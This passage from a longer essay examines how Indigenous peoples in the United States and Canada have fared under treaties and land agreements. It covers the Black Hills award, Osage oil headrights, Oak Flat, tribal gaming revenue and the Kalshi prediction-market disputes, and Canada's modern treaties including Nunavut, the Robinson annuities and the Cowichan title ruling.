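The tribes argue that taking the money would amount to a sale, PBS (2011) reported. Their concern has a legal basis, because payment of an Indian Claims Commission award discharges the government from further claims over the same land. The tribes want land, and much of the Black Hills is national forest, which the government could return without evicting anyone. In the 1980s, Senator Bill Bradley introduced a bill to return 1.3 million acres, but it failed. McGraw Hill's *Oceti Sakowin Fight for Ownership of the Black Hills* describes a later proposal for federal land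 there, the He Sapa Restoration Act, drafted by Sioux leaders. A Lakota youth organisation has also bought land next to Bear Butte, a sacred mountain near the hills, according to Fortune (2024).

The Sioux have refused compensation for the Black Hills despite widespread poverty. PBS's *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion* reported that the county containing much of the Pine Ridge Reservation had an average income of $8,000 and that half its children lived in poverty. Some tribal members have sued to have the money paid out, arguing that the government will never return the hills.

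Nobody outside the government and the tribes knows exactly how much the fund holds. In 2025 a CNN reporter asked the Interior Department for the balance, and the Oglala Sioux Tribe objected. The tribe argued that a published figure would weaken it in business negotiations and put pressure on it to distribute the money (Nauman, 2025). *Black Hills holy lands still not for sale* (Nauman, 2025) puts the common guess at over $1 billion, while Teaching American History gives more than $2 billion. Some of the higher totals may include a second award, of about $44 million before interest, for other Sioux land. A balance of $2 billion would be nearly a quarter of the $8.8 billion that the Bureau of Trust Funds Administration (2026) manages for all tribes and individual Native account holders together.

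### Osage oil: keeping the minerals and losing the money

The Osage Nation had a stronger legal position than the Sioux. In the 1870s it used money from the sale of its Kansas land to buy a reservation in what is now northern Oklahoma from the Cherokee. The land was rocky and poor for farming, which some Osage leaders saw as an advantage because settlers would not want it. The Dawes Act exempted the reservation from allotment, so when Congress wanted to divide it, the Osage could bargain. By then drillers had found oil, and both sides knew the minerals might be worth more than the surface.

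Under the Osage Allotment Act of 1906, each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received a share of the surface, about 657 acres. The nation kept everything underground as common property, with the United States as trustee. Each person on the roll also received a headright, an equal share of the income from the minerals. The act protected this arrangement for only 25 years, but Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 1978.

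In 1925 a headright paid about $13,200, so a family with five of them received $66,000. Osage families were among the richest in the world per capita. But children born after the roll closed could get a headright only by inheritance, and this rule soon put headright holders in danger.

Congress and the Oklahoma courts kept many Osage from controlling their income. Officials presumed that adults with half or more Osage ancestry needed supervision unless they held a certificate of competency. From 1921 the law limited most of them to $1,000 every three months, however much they had earned. County courts appointed guardians, usually local white lawyers and businessmen, who approved purchases and managed the rest of the money. A guardian could buy a car, charge the ward's account several times the price and keep the difference, or send the ward to shops that paid him a commission. One estimate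 from the period was that guardians had stolen at least $8 million by 1925.

Osage people under restriction couldn't freely sell their headrights, but outsiders could inherit them. William Hale, a cattleman, arranged the murder of relatives of Mollie Burkhart, an Osage woman married to his nephew, so that their headrights would pass to her and eventually to her husband. The killers shot one of her sisters and blew up the house of another. The usual count is at least two dozen deaths from 1921 to 1926, though many were never properly investigated. The tribe had to pay the federal government about $20,000 to investigate. A jury convicted Hale in 1929, four years after Congress barred most outsiders from inheriting headrights from people of half or more Osage ancestry.

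*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* recommends property that its owners cannot sell, and headrights were close to that. The restriction on sale prevented a quick sell-off like the one in Russia, but it made marriage, guardianship and murder more profitable ways to get the same income. Non-Osage people and institutions now hold about a quarter of all headrights. In 2011 the United States paid the Osage $380 million to settle claims that it had mismanaged their trust assets.

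### Oak Flat: a sacred site in a defence bill

Oak Flat, or Chi'chil Biłdagoteel, is a place of worship for Western Apaches about 60 miles east of Phoenix. It lies outside any reservation, on land that the United States took from the Apache in the nineteenth century. The Eisenhower administration closed 760 acres there to mining in 1955. Geologists later found one of the world's largest untapped copper deposits more than a mile below. Resolution Copper wants to mine it by block caving, which means removing the ore from below so that the rock above collapses. This would leave a crater nearly two miles wide where Apaches hold ceremonies. Resolution Copper is owned by BHP and Rio Tinto, the company that blew up the ancient rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Australia.

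Bills to give the company the land in an exchange failed repeatedly. In December 2014 supporters in Congress attached the exchange to the annual defence bill, which members were very unlikely to vote down over a land deal in Arizona. The company would get about 2,400 acres in return for some 5,300 acres elsewhere. The rider required the Forest Service to consult tribes and publish an environmental review, then transfer the land within 60 days, whatever the review found.

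Apache Stronghold, a group led by the former San Carlos Apache chairman Wendsler Nosie, sued under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which bars the government from substantially burdening religious practice without a compelling reason. In March 2024 the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled against the group six to five. The majority followed a 1988 precedent about a road through a sacred forest and held that the government does not impose such a burden merely by disposing of its own land. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2025. Justice Gorsuch, the author of *McGirt*, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented and asked whether the Court would have let the government demolish a historic cathedral after so little consideration.

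Other lawsuits challenged the environmental review, and in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit halted the transfer a day before it was due. On 13 March 2026 a panel of the same court voted two to one to stop blocking it. On 29 September the court refused to rehear the case, and Chief Judge Mary Murguia called the earlier ruling a "tragic error" (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026, *Appeals Court Declines to Reconsider Oak Flat Land Transfer*). Eleven judges criticised the refusal and urged the Supreme Court to intervene (Rickert, 2026, *Eleven Ninth Circuit Judges Urge Supreme Court to Protect Oak Flat*). The challenge to the review continues in the district court, but the plaintiffs no longer have an order blocking the transfer.

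Resolution Copper (2026) announced in July that it had put $54 million into a permanent endowment for tribes. As in the Black Hills case, the endowment offers money in place of land, although here the money comes before the damage.

Legislators still use the annual defence bill to pursue land swaps. In December 2026 the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes of Idaho were fighting a swap in that year's bill that would give the company Simplot more room for phosphate waste. Courts had blocked the swap because of the tribes' treaty rights, according to Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho’s Shoshone-Bannock Tribes push back against BLM, Simplot land swap* (2026). If Congress enacts the swap, it will go ahead despite the tribes' success in court.

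### Whether discoveries cause breaches or speed them up

The rest of the Great Sioux Reservation allows a comparison. The same treaty and consent rule covered it, but it had no gold rush. In 1889 Congress broke it into smaller reservations and opened about 9 million acres to settlers, this time after officials had collected signatures from three-quarters of the men. The Sioux lost the gold country nine years after the treaty and this grassland after twenty-one. Gold seems to have brought the loss forward by about twelve years and led the government to skip even the formality of consent. The comparison is rough, because the gold rush also brought in the towns and railways that made the grassland worth having.

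Allotment points the same way. Settlers wanted most of that land for farms and pasture, so minerals were clearly not necessary for a breach.

Large data sets are of limited help here. The 2021 comparison by Farrell and colleagues also found that the land tribes still hold is less likely to lie over valuable oil and gas. The United States could have taken land for its minerals, or it could equally have moved people early on to land that seemed poor in every respect, decades before anyone drilled. To distinguish these explanations, a study would have to date each discovery and each loss, and compare similar reservations with and without a find.

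Some discoveries have not led to a taking. The Northern Cheyenne of Montana live above billions of tons of coal. In 1973 their council asked the Interior Department to cancel leases it had approved on more than half of the reservation, and in 1980 Congress provided for their cancellation. In February 2026 the Forest Service approved 18 exploratory boreholes for graphite near Pe' Sla, a sacred meadow in the Black Hills. Nine tribes sued, and a judge halted the drilling in May (Buffalo's Fire, *Federal judge halts drilling near Pe' Sla in Black Hills*, 2026). Newsday reported that the company then withdrew its plan. Off reserved land, a federal judge has upheld the government's ban on the Pebble copper and gold mine in Alaska (Alaska Beacon, *Federal judge upholds EPA's extraordinary ban of Pebble Mine in Alaska*, 2026). The mine threatened a famous salmon run, so commercial fishermen joined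 tribes in opposing it. Greenland's parliament blocked the Kvanefjeld mine with a law against uranium mining.

The kind of mineral seems to matter as well as its value. Thousands of men with pans and shovels could take gold from the Black Hills unless soldiers stopped them, and illegal miners do much the same on Yanomami land in Brazil. Mining coal or graphite requires a company with a permit, and a court can stop that company with a single order. But this protection fails when the government wants the mine, as at Oak Flat.

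Discoveries also show that the parties can overvalue a guarantee when they make it. Suppose a state signs treaties for 100 tracts and would lose 50 units by breaking any one of them. Each tract is worth 10 units as pasture, but one of them, and nobody knows which, hides minerals worth 1,000. On the day of signing, the average tract is worth about 20 units, well under 50, so every treaty looks safe. When the minerals are found, the state keeps 99 treaties but breaks the other one, taking about half the total value of the land.

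The weaker side can reduce this risk if it knows to ask for rights to resources that have not yet been found. The Osage act assigned "oil, gas, coal, or other minerals" to the nation in advance, so later finds required no new agreement, and the Osage still own their minerals. The Fort Laramie treaty promised the land as a whole and did not mention gold, though more precise wording would probably not have saved the Black Hills once the Army stopped guarding them.

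## Tribal self-government and the money that supports it

The Osage had oil under their land, but most reservations had no comparable resource. For much of the twentieth century, federal officials ran the schools, clinics and police on those reservations and decided how much to spend on them. In the 1950s Congress tried to end this arrangement by abolishing the tribes' legal status.

### From termination to self-determination

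In August 1953 Congress resolved to free Indians from federal supervision "as rapidly as possible". Supporters presented the policy, known as termination, as equal citizenship. In practice Congress openly repealed tribes' protections, without a gold rush or a war to prompt it. It passed separate acts that ended federal recognition of particular tribes, took their land out of trust and exposed it to state taxes. These acts terminated more than 100 tribes and bands, most of them small.

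The Menominee of Wisconsin owned a forest and a sawmill, and Congress chose them for termination partly because they seemed prosperous enough to manage alone. After termination took effect in 1961, their hospital closed, and the corporation that now held their land sold lakeside lots to outsiders to raise money. Menominee campaigners persuaded Congress to restore the tribe in 1973.

President Richard Nixon rejected termination in a message to Congress in July 1970. Tribes had given up land in return for federal services, so in his view the government was not free to stop providing them. He also pointed out that the threat of termination discouraged tribes from governing themselves, because a tribe that managed well might lose its federal protection. Nixon proposed letting tribes take over federal programmes and keep the funding. Congress did not formally repudiate the 1953 resolution until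 1988.

The Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act of 1975 put Nixon's proposal into law. A tribal council passes a resolution asking to run a federal service, such as the local clinic. Under the act as later amended, the federal agency has 90 days to respond and can refuse only on listed grounds, such as a risk to trust assets. If the agency agrees, it pays the tribe at least what it would have spent itself, plus overheads. The tribe hires the staff, can redesign the service, and can hand the programme back. Tribes now manage more than half of the Indian Health Service's budget in this way.

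These contracts are easier to enforce than most treaties were. For years Congress appropriated too little to cover the contracts' overheads, and in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that the government still had to pay those overheads in full. But Congress still decides the clinic's base funding each year.

### From Cabazon to the Gaming Act

Tribal governments have few ways to raise their own money. They can't tax land that the United States holds in trust, and many of their citizens are poor. In the 1980s two small peoples in southern California, the Cabazon and Morongo Bands, were raising money from bingo. California law allowed bingo only for charity, with prizes of up to $250, and the state tried to enforce those limits on the reservations.

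California relied on a termination-era law from 1953 that had given it criminal jurisdiction over reservations. In *California v. Cabazon Band of Mission Indians* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled for the bands by six votes to three. The Court distinguished between conduct that a state prohibits and conduct that it merely regulates. California ran a lottery and allowed betting on horses, so it regulated gambling rather than prohibited it, and the 1953 law had not given it general regulatory power over tribes. The Court also gave weight to the fact that the reservations had no natural resources to exploit and that the games were the bands' only source of income.

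Congress could have reversed the ruling. Instead, twenty months later, it passed the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act (the Gaming Act), which confirmed tribes' right to run games but gave states a say over the most profitable ones.

| Class | Games | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| I | Traditional and social games for small prizes | The tribe alone |
| II | Bingo, and card games in which players bet against each other | The tribe, under federal oversight |
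| III | Everything else, including slot machines, blackjack and sports betting | The tribe, under a compact (a negotiated agreement) with the state |

The act required states to negotiate compacts in good faith and let tribes sue states that did not. In *Seminole Tribe of Florida v. Florida* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down that remedy, ruling that Congress could not expose states to such lawsuits without their consent. States have since had much more bargaining power. They may not tax tribal casinos, but they can ask for a share of the revenue in exchange for something of value, usually a promise to keep competitors out. Connecticut's two casino tribes, for example, agreed to pay 25% of their slot machine revenue for exclusivity.

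### Who earns the money

Tribal gaming took in a record $46.2 billion in fiscal year 2025, 5.3% more than the year before. That total is what players lost, before the casinos paid wages or other costs. The figures come from the *FY 2025 Gross Gaming Revenue Report* (2026) by the National Indian Gaming Commission (NIGC), the federal regulator that the Gaming Act created.

A few large casinos earn most of the gaming revenue. About 9% of the 545 operations earned 56% of it, an average of over $500 million each, while 54% of operations shared about 5%, an average of less than $8 million each. Location explains much of the difference. The 88 operations in the commission's Sacramento region earned $12.6 billion, while the 44 in the Rapid City region, on the northern Plains, earned $0.4 billion.

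These figures understate the inequality in one respect, because they leave out tribes without gaming. The NIGC counts 246 tribes with gaming establishments, fewer than half of the roughly 575 federally recognised tribes. The figures also don't show income per person. The same casino revenue can make everyone rich in a tribe of a few hundred people near a city, but cover only part of a health service for a nation of tens of thousands.

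### What casino money has changed

In *The Social and Economic Impact of Native American Casinos* (2002), the economists William Evans and Julie Topoleski compared tribes before and after they opened casinos, using tribes without casinos to account for wider trends. Four years after an opening, tribal employment was 26% higher. The tribe's population had grown by about 12%, partly because young adults moved back, and the share of adults who worked but remained poor had fallen by 14%. But bankruptcies, violent crime, car theft and larceny rose by about 10% in counties with a casino.

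The before-and-after design controls for lasting differences between tribes, such as distance from a city, but not for the possibility that a tribe opened a casino because its local economy was already improving. Some of the 26% may therefore have occurred without the casino.

Casinos bring jobs and income at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them helps. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose ancestors avoided removal, opened a casino in North Carolina in 1997 and then began paying part of the profits equally to all its members, whether or not they worked. These payments made the effect of the income easier to study. By chance, researchers had been following 1,420 local children since 1993, about a quarter of them Cherokee.

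Randall Akee and colleagues used these records in *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (2010). Children who were 9 when the research began lived at home for several years while their parents received the payments, whereas those who were 13 had almost grown up by the time the payments started. The economists measured the difference in outcomes between the younger and older Cherokee children, then subtracted the same difference among their non-Cherokee neighbours. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21 and cut the chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22%. Parents did not work less after receiving the payments.

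This is good evidence that unconditional income helped poor children, though it comes from one people in one place. Part of the gain in schooling may have come from money the band also set aside for each child and released at 18 only to those who had finished high school. The younger children stood to receive more of this money. The regular payments also did some harm. In a 2011 study, Tim Bruckner and colleagues found more accidental deaths among the Cherokee in the months when large payments arrived.

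### Whether self-rule itself brings growth

The Harvard Project on American Indian Economic Development, which Stephen Cornell and Joseph Kalt started in the 1980s, has long argued that tribes prosper when they make their own decisions and have capable institutions to carry them out. One of its best-known pieces of evidence is *Bureaucrats and Indians* (1994), in which Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves compared 75 tribes that had commercial forests. They found that productivity was higher and logs sold for better prices where tribal foresters had replaced federal ones.

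Jonathan Taylor and Kalt made a broader comparison in *American Indians on Reservations* (2005). Between 1990 and 2000, real income per person grew by 36% on reservations with gaming, 21% on those without, and 11% in the United States as a whole. The growth on reservations without gaming is the important figure for the Harvard argument, because it is hard to attribute to casinos.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Reservation incomes were still less than half the national level in 2000. Growth of 21% on the reservations without gaming therefore added fewer dollars per person than growth of 11% did nationally, and the income gap in dollars widened. The 1990s were also a boom in which poor Americans generally did well. In the timber study, causation may run the other way, since a tribe that already has skilled foresters is more likely to ask for the contract.

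Terry Anderson, co-author of *Raid or Trade?*, and Dominic Parker raised a different objection in *Sovereignty, Credible Commitments, and Economic Prosperity on American Indian Reservations* (2008). They found that incomes grew faster between 1969 and 1999 on reservations where state courts had jurisdiction than on those where tribal courts did. They explain this as the commitment problem in reverse, since an outside lender may fear that a sovereign tribe will change the rules once the money is spent. A tribe is easier to trust if a state court can enforce its contracts. But the states acquired this jurisdiction mainly under the termination-era law, which did not cover a random set of reservations. A tribe can also keep its own courts and get the same benefit by agreeing to outside enforcement of a particular loan.

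Economic growth is only one argument for self-rule. A nation might reasonably want its own schools and courts even if they made it no richer.

### Sports contracts on prediction markets

In January 2025 Kalshi, an online exchange, began offering contracts on sports. A typical contract pays $1 if a team wins and nothing if it loses, and traders set its price between $0 and $1. This looks very much like a bet, and Kalshi advertised itself as an app for legal sports betting in all 50 states. Sports brought in 95% of its revenue that year, as Nelson (2026) noted for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad*.

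In court, Kalshi argues that the contracts are swaps. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) exclusive jurisdiction over swaps and defined them broadly, to include payments that depend on an event with potential economic consequences. If a bet on a football game is a swap, state gambling law no longer applies to it, and Kalshi argues that tribal law doesn't either. The CFTC's rules prohibit contracts on gaming. But an exchange can certify for itself that a new contract is lawful and list it the next business day, without Congress having to vote on the tribes' position. The contract then stays listed unless the agency steps in.

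Three California tribes sued, and in November 2025 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to block the contracts on their land while the case went on (Bloomberg Government, *Kalshi Prevails Against Tribal Court Ask to Bar Sports Trading*, 2025). On appeal, Kalshi argued that the Gaming Act allows lawsuits only against tribes, states and those acting for them (O'Boyle, *Kalshi argues only tribes, states, or their agents can be sued*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit sided with the tribes in September 2026, finding that they would probably win under the Gaming Act (Law360, *9th Circ. Greenlights Blocking Kalshi Contracts On Tribal Land*). On 4 November, Corley barred the contracts on the land of two of the tribes.

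The next day the CFTC told exchanges that they generally may not restrict traders by location within the United States, and gave them 30 days to remove such restrictions or explain why they could not (Oxendine, 2026, *Indian Gaming Prediction Markets and Legal Challenges*). On 23 November a judge in New Mexico gave Kalshi 14 days to block users on the land of four more tribes, by geofencing or other means (Oxendine, 2026, *Four New Mexico tribes secure court order blocking Kalshi sports contracts*). Kalshi therefore had to answer the CFTC, which objects to such restrictions, by 5 December and impose them under the court order by 7 December. The guidance probably doesn't defeat the injunctions, since the CFTC promised to consider individual circumstances and a court order is a good reason to keep a restriction.

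Even if the tribes won these cases outright, an injunction would cover only people on tribal land, and customers could still place the same bets from home. The tribes' exclusivity beyond their reservations depends on state law, so the states' lawsuits may matter more to them than their own. In April 2026 the Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*). In August the Ninth Circuit sided with Nevada, holding that the contracts were probably not swaps. The Supreme Court has not yet settled the question. By 9 November, three appeals courts had split two to one and three petitions were pending before the Court (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*).

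Most states now side with the tribes. Twenty-seven, including California, supported the California tribes in the *Brief of Massachusetts, California, 25 Other States, and the District of Columbia*. The Cabazon Band, which won its case against California in 1987, has joined 39 states in asking the Supreme Court to hear New Jersey's case, according to *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (Tupikova, 2026). States want to protect their own gambling laws and taxes, and many also receive a share of casino revenue.

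At least one tribe is working with Kalshi instead of fighting it. *A Louisiana Tribe Launches the First Tribal Prediction Market on Kalshi's Rails* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the Tunica-Biloxi Tribe of Louisiana launched its own prediction market through Kalshi two days after the Ninth Circuit ruled for the California tribes.

The immediate losses are probably modest, because casinos earn most of their money from slot machines. But if the Supreme Court accepts Kalshi's argument, other companies will have a strong incentive to design more casino games that count as swaps. The Gaming Act and the tribes' compacts would remain in force, but the exclusivity tribes pay for would be worth much less. This erosion would be hard to undo. A court can revive a reservation boundary after a century of neglect, as in *McGirt*, but it can't bring back customers who have spent ten years betting on their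 phones.

### Does the income make tribes more independent?

Casino income arguably lets tribes exercise their autonomy in practice. A right to run a clinic is of little use without money to pay doctors, and a tribe can spend casino profits on things Congress would never fund, including lawsuits against the federal government. But the income depends on a legal exception that others can withdraw, so a tribe that builds its budget around casinos may become more dependent on them. Greenland's government faces a similar question about whether its block grant from Denmark increases its autonomy or its dependence.

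The first reading has better evidence behind it. The gains in employment and schooling were large, and tribes without casinos are also dependent, because they rely more heavily on what Congress appropriates each year. Casino income is also better protected than a federal grant. Tribes share it with many states, so Congress could not openly end it without taking revenue from those states too. Indigenous peoples rarely have that kind of protection.

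The second reading is a fair warning that the income may not last. Exclusivity that protects $46 billion a year attracts more competitors than a bingo hall did, and some of its protectors could change sides. A state that could earn more by taxing online betting companies than from its compacts would have little reason to keep defending the tribes. The risk is greatest for tribes that depend on a single large casino, and smaller for those that have used the profits to buy other businesses. It hardly applies on much of the northern Plains, where casinos earn too little to replace federal money.

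## Canada: modern land claims agreements and the gap between signing and carrying out

Canada stopped making treaties in the 1920s and began again in 1975. It now has 26 modern treaties, also called comprehensive land claims agreements, and the constitution protects them. Few of the peoples who signed them complain that Canada has taken the land back. They complain that governments leave much of the rest undone. (All sums in this section are in Canadian dollars.)

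### Why Canada started negotiating again

From 1927 to 1951, federal law made it an offence to raise money for an Indian land claim without official permission. As late as 1969, the federal government dismissed claims to unceded land as too vague to settle.

The Nisga'a of British Columbia had never signed a treaty, and they sued for recognition that they still held title to their land. In *Calder* (1973) the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them. Three judges thought the title had ended, three thought it survived, and the seventh rejected the case because the Nisga'a had not obtained the province's permission to sue. But six judges accepted that Aboriginal title, a people's collective right to the land it occupied before the Crown claimed sovereignty, was part of Canadian law. Brown (2026), in *Bill C-39, DRIPA, Gitxaała and the unfinished land question in BC*, stresses that this title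 did not depend on government recognition. The Sioux claim to compensation, by contrast, rested on a treaty. In August 1973 the federal government announced that it would negotiate land claims.

In Quebec the pressure came from a huge hydroelectric project, which the province announced in 1971 for the rivers east of James Bay without asking the Cree and Inuit who hunted there. Justice Albert Malouf ordered the work to stop in November 1973. An appeals court lifted the order a week later, but the lawsuit still threatened a project worth billions, and Quebec chose to settle. Under the James Bay and Northern Quebec Agreement of 1975, the Cree and Inuit gave up their claims to about a million square kilometres. They received $225 million, control of the land around their villages, exclusive hunting rights over a larger area, and their own school and health boards.

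Quebec got its dams quickly, while the Cree waited years for basic services. In 1980 gastroenteritis killed several infants in villages that still lacked proper water and sewers. Relations improved after Quebec wanted to divert another river. In 2002 it agreed to pay the Cree about $3.5 billion over 50 years, and they dropped their lawsuits and accepted the diversion. The Cree could bargain because they still had something Quebec wanted, which most peoples don't once they have signed.

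Section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982 "recognized and affirmed" the "existing aboriginal and treaty rights" of Indigenous peoples. An amendment the next year confirmed that land claims agreements count as treaties. In *Sparrow* (1990) the Supreme Court held that a government can still limit these rights, but it must show a serious purpose, interfere as little as it can, and pay fair compensation if it expropriates. Before 1982 Parliament could extinguish a right by passing a clear enough law, and section 35 did not revive rights already extinguished. Parliament no longer has that power, so Canada has no equivalent of *Lone Wolf*. Repealing section 35 would require the consent of Parliament and of at least seven provinces that together have at least half the population.

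Canada has thus made open repeal very hard. Erosion is a different matter.

### The Nunavut Agreement

The Inuit of the central and eastern Arctic signed the Nunavut Agreement in May 1993. They surrendered Aboriginal title to around two million square kilometres, a fifth of Canada. In return they received ownership of about 350,000 square kilometres, with mineral rights on roughly a tenth of it, and $1.148 billion over 14 years. A companion law created the territory of Nunavut in 1999. All residents vote for its government, and Inuit control it because they are about 85% of the population.

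The agreement also set up co-management boards for wildlife, land use planning, water and the review of new projects. Inuit organisations nominate about half of the members, and governments choose most of the others. The boards give Inuit more power than consultation would, but usually less than a veto would. In 2022 the review board advised against a company's proposal to double the output of the Mary River iron mine, partly because of the risk to narwhal. The federal minister agreed, but could lawfully have decided otherwise.

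In Article 23, the federal and territorial governments agreed to raise Inuit employment in Nunavut's public service to a representative level, about 85%, at every rank. In 2006 Thomas Berger, the lawyer who had argued *Calder* for the Nisga'a, reported to the parties that Inuit held about 45% of the territorial government's jobs, mostly junior ones. He mainly blamed the schools, because few Inuit finished with the qualifications the jobs required. The share has since stayed at around half. In a workforce of 4,000, that is about 1,400 jobs short of the 85% target.

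The agreement had an arbitration board for disputes like this one, but a case could go to it only if both sides agreed, so the stronger party could block arbitration. The federal government refused every time the Inuit organisation, Nunavut Tunngavik, asked for arbitration.

Nunavut Tunngavik sued Canada in December 2006 for $1 billion. One of its complaints was that Canada had failed for years to produce a promised general plan for monitoring the territory's environment and society. In 2012 a judge ordered Canada to pay $14.8 million, roughly what it had saved by not producing the plan. The appeals court agreed that Canada had broken the agreement but overturned the award and sent the question of damages to trial. The parties settled in May 2015, before any trial. Canada paid $255.5 million, most of it for training Inuit, and accepted changes to how disputes go to arbitration.

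### Why duties to act fail quietly

Different parts of the Nunavut Agreement fared very differently, though the same government signed all of them on the same day.

| Promise | Terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Title to about 350,000 km² | Mapped parcels | Inuit received it in 1993 |
| $1.148 billion | A payment schedule | Canada paid it by 2007 |
| A territory of Nunavut | A date in the companion law | Opened on 1 April 1999 |
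| General monitoring plan | No date or budget | Missing for over a decade |
| Representative Inuit employment | No date or budget | About half, against 85% |

Canada kept the promises that specified land boundaries, a sum of money or a date. Comparing these with its other promises isn't perfectly fair, because a government can make a payment more easily than it can train several hundred Inuit accountants. But the monitoring plan needed only officials and money, so this difficulty doesn't excuse the failure to carry it out.

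A duty to act is harder to enforce than a duty to refrain, such as keeping settlers out. Breaching a duty to refrain takes an action, so there is a date, a culprit and usually a witness, and a court can order the culprit to stop. A government can breach a duty to act by doing too little. Canada's failure to hire enough Inuit, for example, did not happen on any particular day in 1997 or 2004, and each year's shortfall had its own plausible explanation. To sue, the weaker side has to prove how much the government should have done by a given date, often from records the government keeps.

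The state's incentives also differ. Seizing the land in the valley example cost the state 50 units. Suppose the state has also promised to run a school at 10 units a year. Breaking this promise costs nothing and saves 10 units in the first year, and the state doesn't need a shift in power to do it. After nine years it has saved 90 units. If the people then sue, with an even chance of recovering all of it, the state can still expect to keep 45. The 2012 award would have removed much of this gain by making Canada hand over what it had saved.

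### Audits, complaints and a commissioner

Canada's Auditor General found much the same problem in repeated audits of these agreements. In 2003 the office criticised the responsible federal department for following the letter of the Nunavut and Gwich'in agreements but neglecting their spirit, and for counting meetings held instead of results. In 2007 it found that the department still had no strategy for carrying out the Inuvialuit agreement in the western Arctic, 23 years after it took effect. A later audit of the Labrador Inuit agreement described long disputes over fisheries and housing that the official dispute process had not settled.

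Treaty holders formed the Land Claims Agreements Coalition in 2003. Its members complain that officials treat a treaty as a deal closed at signing, and that only one department feels bound by promises the whole government made. The Nisga'a, who got their treaty in 2000, can also end up spending time and money meant for services to their citizens on enforcing it, according to Windspeaker's *Treaty Nations seek relief from costly disputes* (2026).

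The coalition mainly asked for an independent watchdog. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) acknowledges that a Senate committee backed the idea in 2008. In February 2023 the government promised to work out options with its treaty partners within six months. It introduced a bill in October 2024, but that bill lapsed before the 2025 election. The government then introduced a second, Bill C-10, which became law on 19 November 2026.

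The new Commissioner for Modern Treaty Implementation will review and audit federal bodies' work on modern treaties and report to Parliament. Ministers must consult the treaty partners on the appointment, which lasts seven years and can be renewed once (Bulowski, 2026, *Canada to have independent modern treaty commissioner*). The budget is $10.6 million over four years, or about $100,000 per treaty per year.

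The commissioner cannot order a department to do anything. The departments remain responsible for meeting the obligations, as Nunatsiaq News reports in *Bill C-10 becomes law, creates modern treaty watchdog* (2026). Regular audits should still help treaty holders prove their case in court by giving them an official record of what the government failed to do and when. The audits are less likely to embarrass the departments into acting, because the Auditor General had already been embarrassing them since at least 2003.

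### Four dollars a head

Older treaties also contain duties to act. In 1850 William Robinson signed two treaties for the Crown with the Anishinaabe north of Lake Huron and Lake Superior. The Anishinaabe ceded a vast territory in return for reserves, hunting rights and a yearly payment of less than $2 a person. Robinson had little cash to offer, so he promised that the payment would rise if the territory earned enough for the Crown to pay more without loss. It could rise to as much as $4 a person, or any "further sum" that the monarch might be "graciously pleased to order".

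The Crown raised the annuity to $4 in 1875 and never raised it again. At 2% inflation, money loses half its value every 35 years, so after 150 years $4 buys what about 20 cents bought at the start. Governments kept paying on time while inflation eroded the payment to almost nothing, and over the same years companies took timber, nickel, gold and uranium out of the region. The citizen's dividend in *AI 2040* could erode in the same way if nobody kept raising it.

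The Anishinaabe sued, and in 2023 beneficiaries of the Huron treaty announced a $10 billion settlement of past claims, with Canada and Ontario each paying half. The Superior First Nations continued their case, and in July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* that the Crown had dishonourably breached both treaties. Justice Mahmud Jamal wrote that the Crown had lost the moral authority to say "trust us". The Court held that the Crown had discretion over whether to pay more than $4, but had to use it honourably, which meant considering an increase from time to time.

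The Court gave the Crown six months to propose a figure, which judges could then review. Canada and Ontario set it at $3.6 billion in January 2025, and the Superior First Nations, who had sought up to $126 billion at trial, contested it in court. So the Crown still makes the first offer on its own debt, but its decision is no longer final. The sums are far larger than the Black Hills award, and the Anishinaabe did not have to accept the loss of anything they still held to receive them. But by then generations of beneficiaries had died, having received only $4 a year.

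### Cowichan: Aboriginal title under private land

Most of British Columbia has no treaty, so Indigenous peoples can still claim Aboriginal title there. The Cowichan, from Vancouver Island, once had a fishing village of 108 longhouses on the Fraser River, in what is now Richmond. Governor James Douglas instructed his chief commissioner of lands, Richard Moody, to reserve such villages for their inhabitants. According to Hickling (2026), in *Case Comment*, Moody had a survey map that showed this village, but he did not reserve it and secretly bought part of the site for himself through an agent. Other officials bought land nearby.

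In August 2025, after a 513-day trial, Justice Barbara Young of the British Columbia Supreme Court ruled that the Cowichan still hold title to about 300 hectares, parts of which now belong to companies and private individuals. No Canadian court had previously declared Aboriginal title over privately owned land (OKT Law, *The Historic Cowichan Decision*, 2025). Young also found that some government-held land should return to the Cowichan, and ordered the Crown to negotiate over the rest.

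The Cowichan had not asked the court to cancel any private owner's title, but many owners were still alarmed because Young called Aboriginal title a "prior and senior right". CJME reported that Premier David Eby promised to "go to the wall" for private property. The province and other defendants appealed. Montrose Properties, which owns about 120 hectares of the land (Gupta, 2026, *First Nation chief says landowner waited too long*), tried to reopen the trial. Young refused in June 2026 and called the attempt an abuse of process.

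Hickling argues that the ruling is narrow and that private owners are safe. He has a good case on the first point, because a claimant must prove exclusive occupation in 1846, the court rejected the Cowichan claim to a larger area, and few villages will have records of conduct like Moody's. The second point is less certain because it depends partly on the Cowichan's choice of remedy, which doesn't bind later claimants. New Brunswick's appeal court, by contrast, refused in December 2025 to allow a declaration of title over private land. The Supreme Court of Canada will probably have to decide.

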